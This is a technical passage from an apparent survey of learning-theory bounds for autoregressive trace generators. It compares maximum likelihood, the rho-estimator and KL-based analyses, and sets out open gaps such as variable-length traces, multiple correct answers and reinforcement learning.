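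When a finite class F contains the true generator, maximum likelihood, which minimises the total log loss on the training tokens, has error at most 2 ln(|F|/δ)/m after m traces, regardless of T. Otherwise, it can select a poor generator. For example, suppose 1 percent of prompts are unusual and F contains two generators. Generator A is perfect on ordinary prompts, but on unusual ones it gives the token 1 a probability of 0.1 at every step, where the true probability is 0.9. Generator B is perfect on unusual prompts but makes the same error on the first token of every ordinary trace.

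A reproduces the true distribution for 99 percent of prompts. Its squared Hellinger distance is at most 0.02, compared with 0.79 for B. Each wrong probability adds 1.76 to the expected log loss, so the loss increases by 0.01 · 1.76 · T for A and 0.99 · 1.76 for B. From T = 100 on, A has the larger loss, and maximum likelihood selects B given enough data. With longer traces, the unusual prompts can be even rarer and still have this effect, so C has to grow at least in proportion to T.

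The traces contain enough information to avoid this growth. Rohatgi and colleagues show that the ρ-estimator achieves a constant C. It compares two generators by the ratio of the probabilities they assign to each whole trace, and applies a bounded function to each ratio so that no single trace can dominate the comparison. But finding the best generator requires searching over pairs of generators, which is impractical for large classes.

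Methods that minimise a sum of separate losses for each token cannot avoid a factor of order T in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The proof uses a class with an independent rule for each step, whose best generator has an error of only 2^(−T), so the proof does not show that the factor is this large when the mismatch is substantial. For models that compute token probabilities from a weighted sum of fixed features, no polynomial-time algorithm can achieve a factor that grows more slowly than every power of T if a subexponential version of the parity assumption holds, though a factor such as √T might still be possible. With binary tokens, learning the trace in blocks of K tokens reduces the factor to order T/K in polynomial time for any constant K.

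Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, argue that the factor T is due to the choice of distance. If one measures errors by the KL divergence between trace distributions, maximum likelihood optimises the right quantity, and C can be arbitrarily close to 1. The other term in their bound grows linearly with T, but more data can reduce it. They assume that, for every generator in F, the true probability of a token is at most a fixed multiple of the probability the generator gives it.

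They also state a lower bound with the same linear growth. It cannot apply to all learners, because Doron-Arad and colleagues give a learner whose expected KL error on whole traces is at most ln(|F| + 1)/m when the class F is finite and contains the true generator. This learner averages the trace probabilities of all generators in F, giving more weight to those that fit the data. If the true generator lies outside F, the same proof gives this bound plus the smallest KL error in F.

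Changing the distance does not make A a better choice for maximum likelihood, though, because B in the example is closer in KL divergence once T reaches 100. If F contained only A, the smallest KL error in F would grow in proportion to T, even though A is perfect for 99 percent of prompts. A constant C is therefore less reassuring when the smallest error in F grows with the length of the trace.

### What the models leave out

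Most of these results fix T in advance, but a language model ends its own answer and may write ten tokens for one prompt and ten thousand for another. Padding the short traces fixes T at the length of the longest one. This does not weaken the guarantee for complete traces from a deterministic generator, because Li's bound allows a stopping rule and does not depend on length. But the bounds for final answers may grow with the longest trace, even if most traces are short.

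The answer in these models is a single token, usually chosen from two possibilities. When Doron-Arad and colleagues first tried to extend the online bound for final answers to k possible tokens, their attempts gave an extra factor of ln k, and they do not know whether it is necessary. Learning to produce an answer with many tokens, such as a proof or a program, is closer to full-trace learning, but full-trace learning counts any deviation from the training trace as an error.

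Many prompts also have several correct answers. A deterministic generator allows only one. A random generator can produce several, but the learner must then match their probabilities to keep the KL error low. Suppose two answers are equally good and the true generator gives each half the time. A learner that always gives the first would satisfy a user, but its KL error is infinite. Hanneke, Mansouri and colleagues handle several correct labels for a single prediction, and *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* allows different traces for the same answer. Neither work covers different traces that lead to different correct answers.

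The learners in this section also receive all their traces from the true generator, or from a source that F approximates. Developers now train language models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates its own traces, so its current behaviour determines which traces it learns from. Doron-Arad and colleagues point out that the training signal typically depends on the final outcome. None of the bounds above accounts for the dependence of the traces on the model's current behaviour.

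Rohatgi and colleagues doubt that their own measure of misspecification is meaningful for training on ordinary text. Their guarantee is useful only if some generator in F is close to the true distribution of whole texts, but small errors in every token accumulate quickly. A squared Hellinger distance of 0.01 at each step grows to 1.99 for texts of 1,000 tokens. The maximum is 2, so the guarantee is then almost vacuous, even with C = 1.
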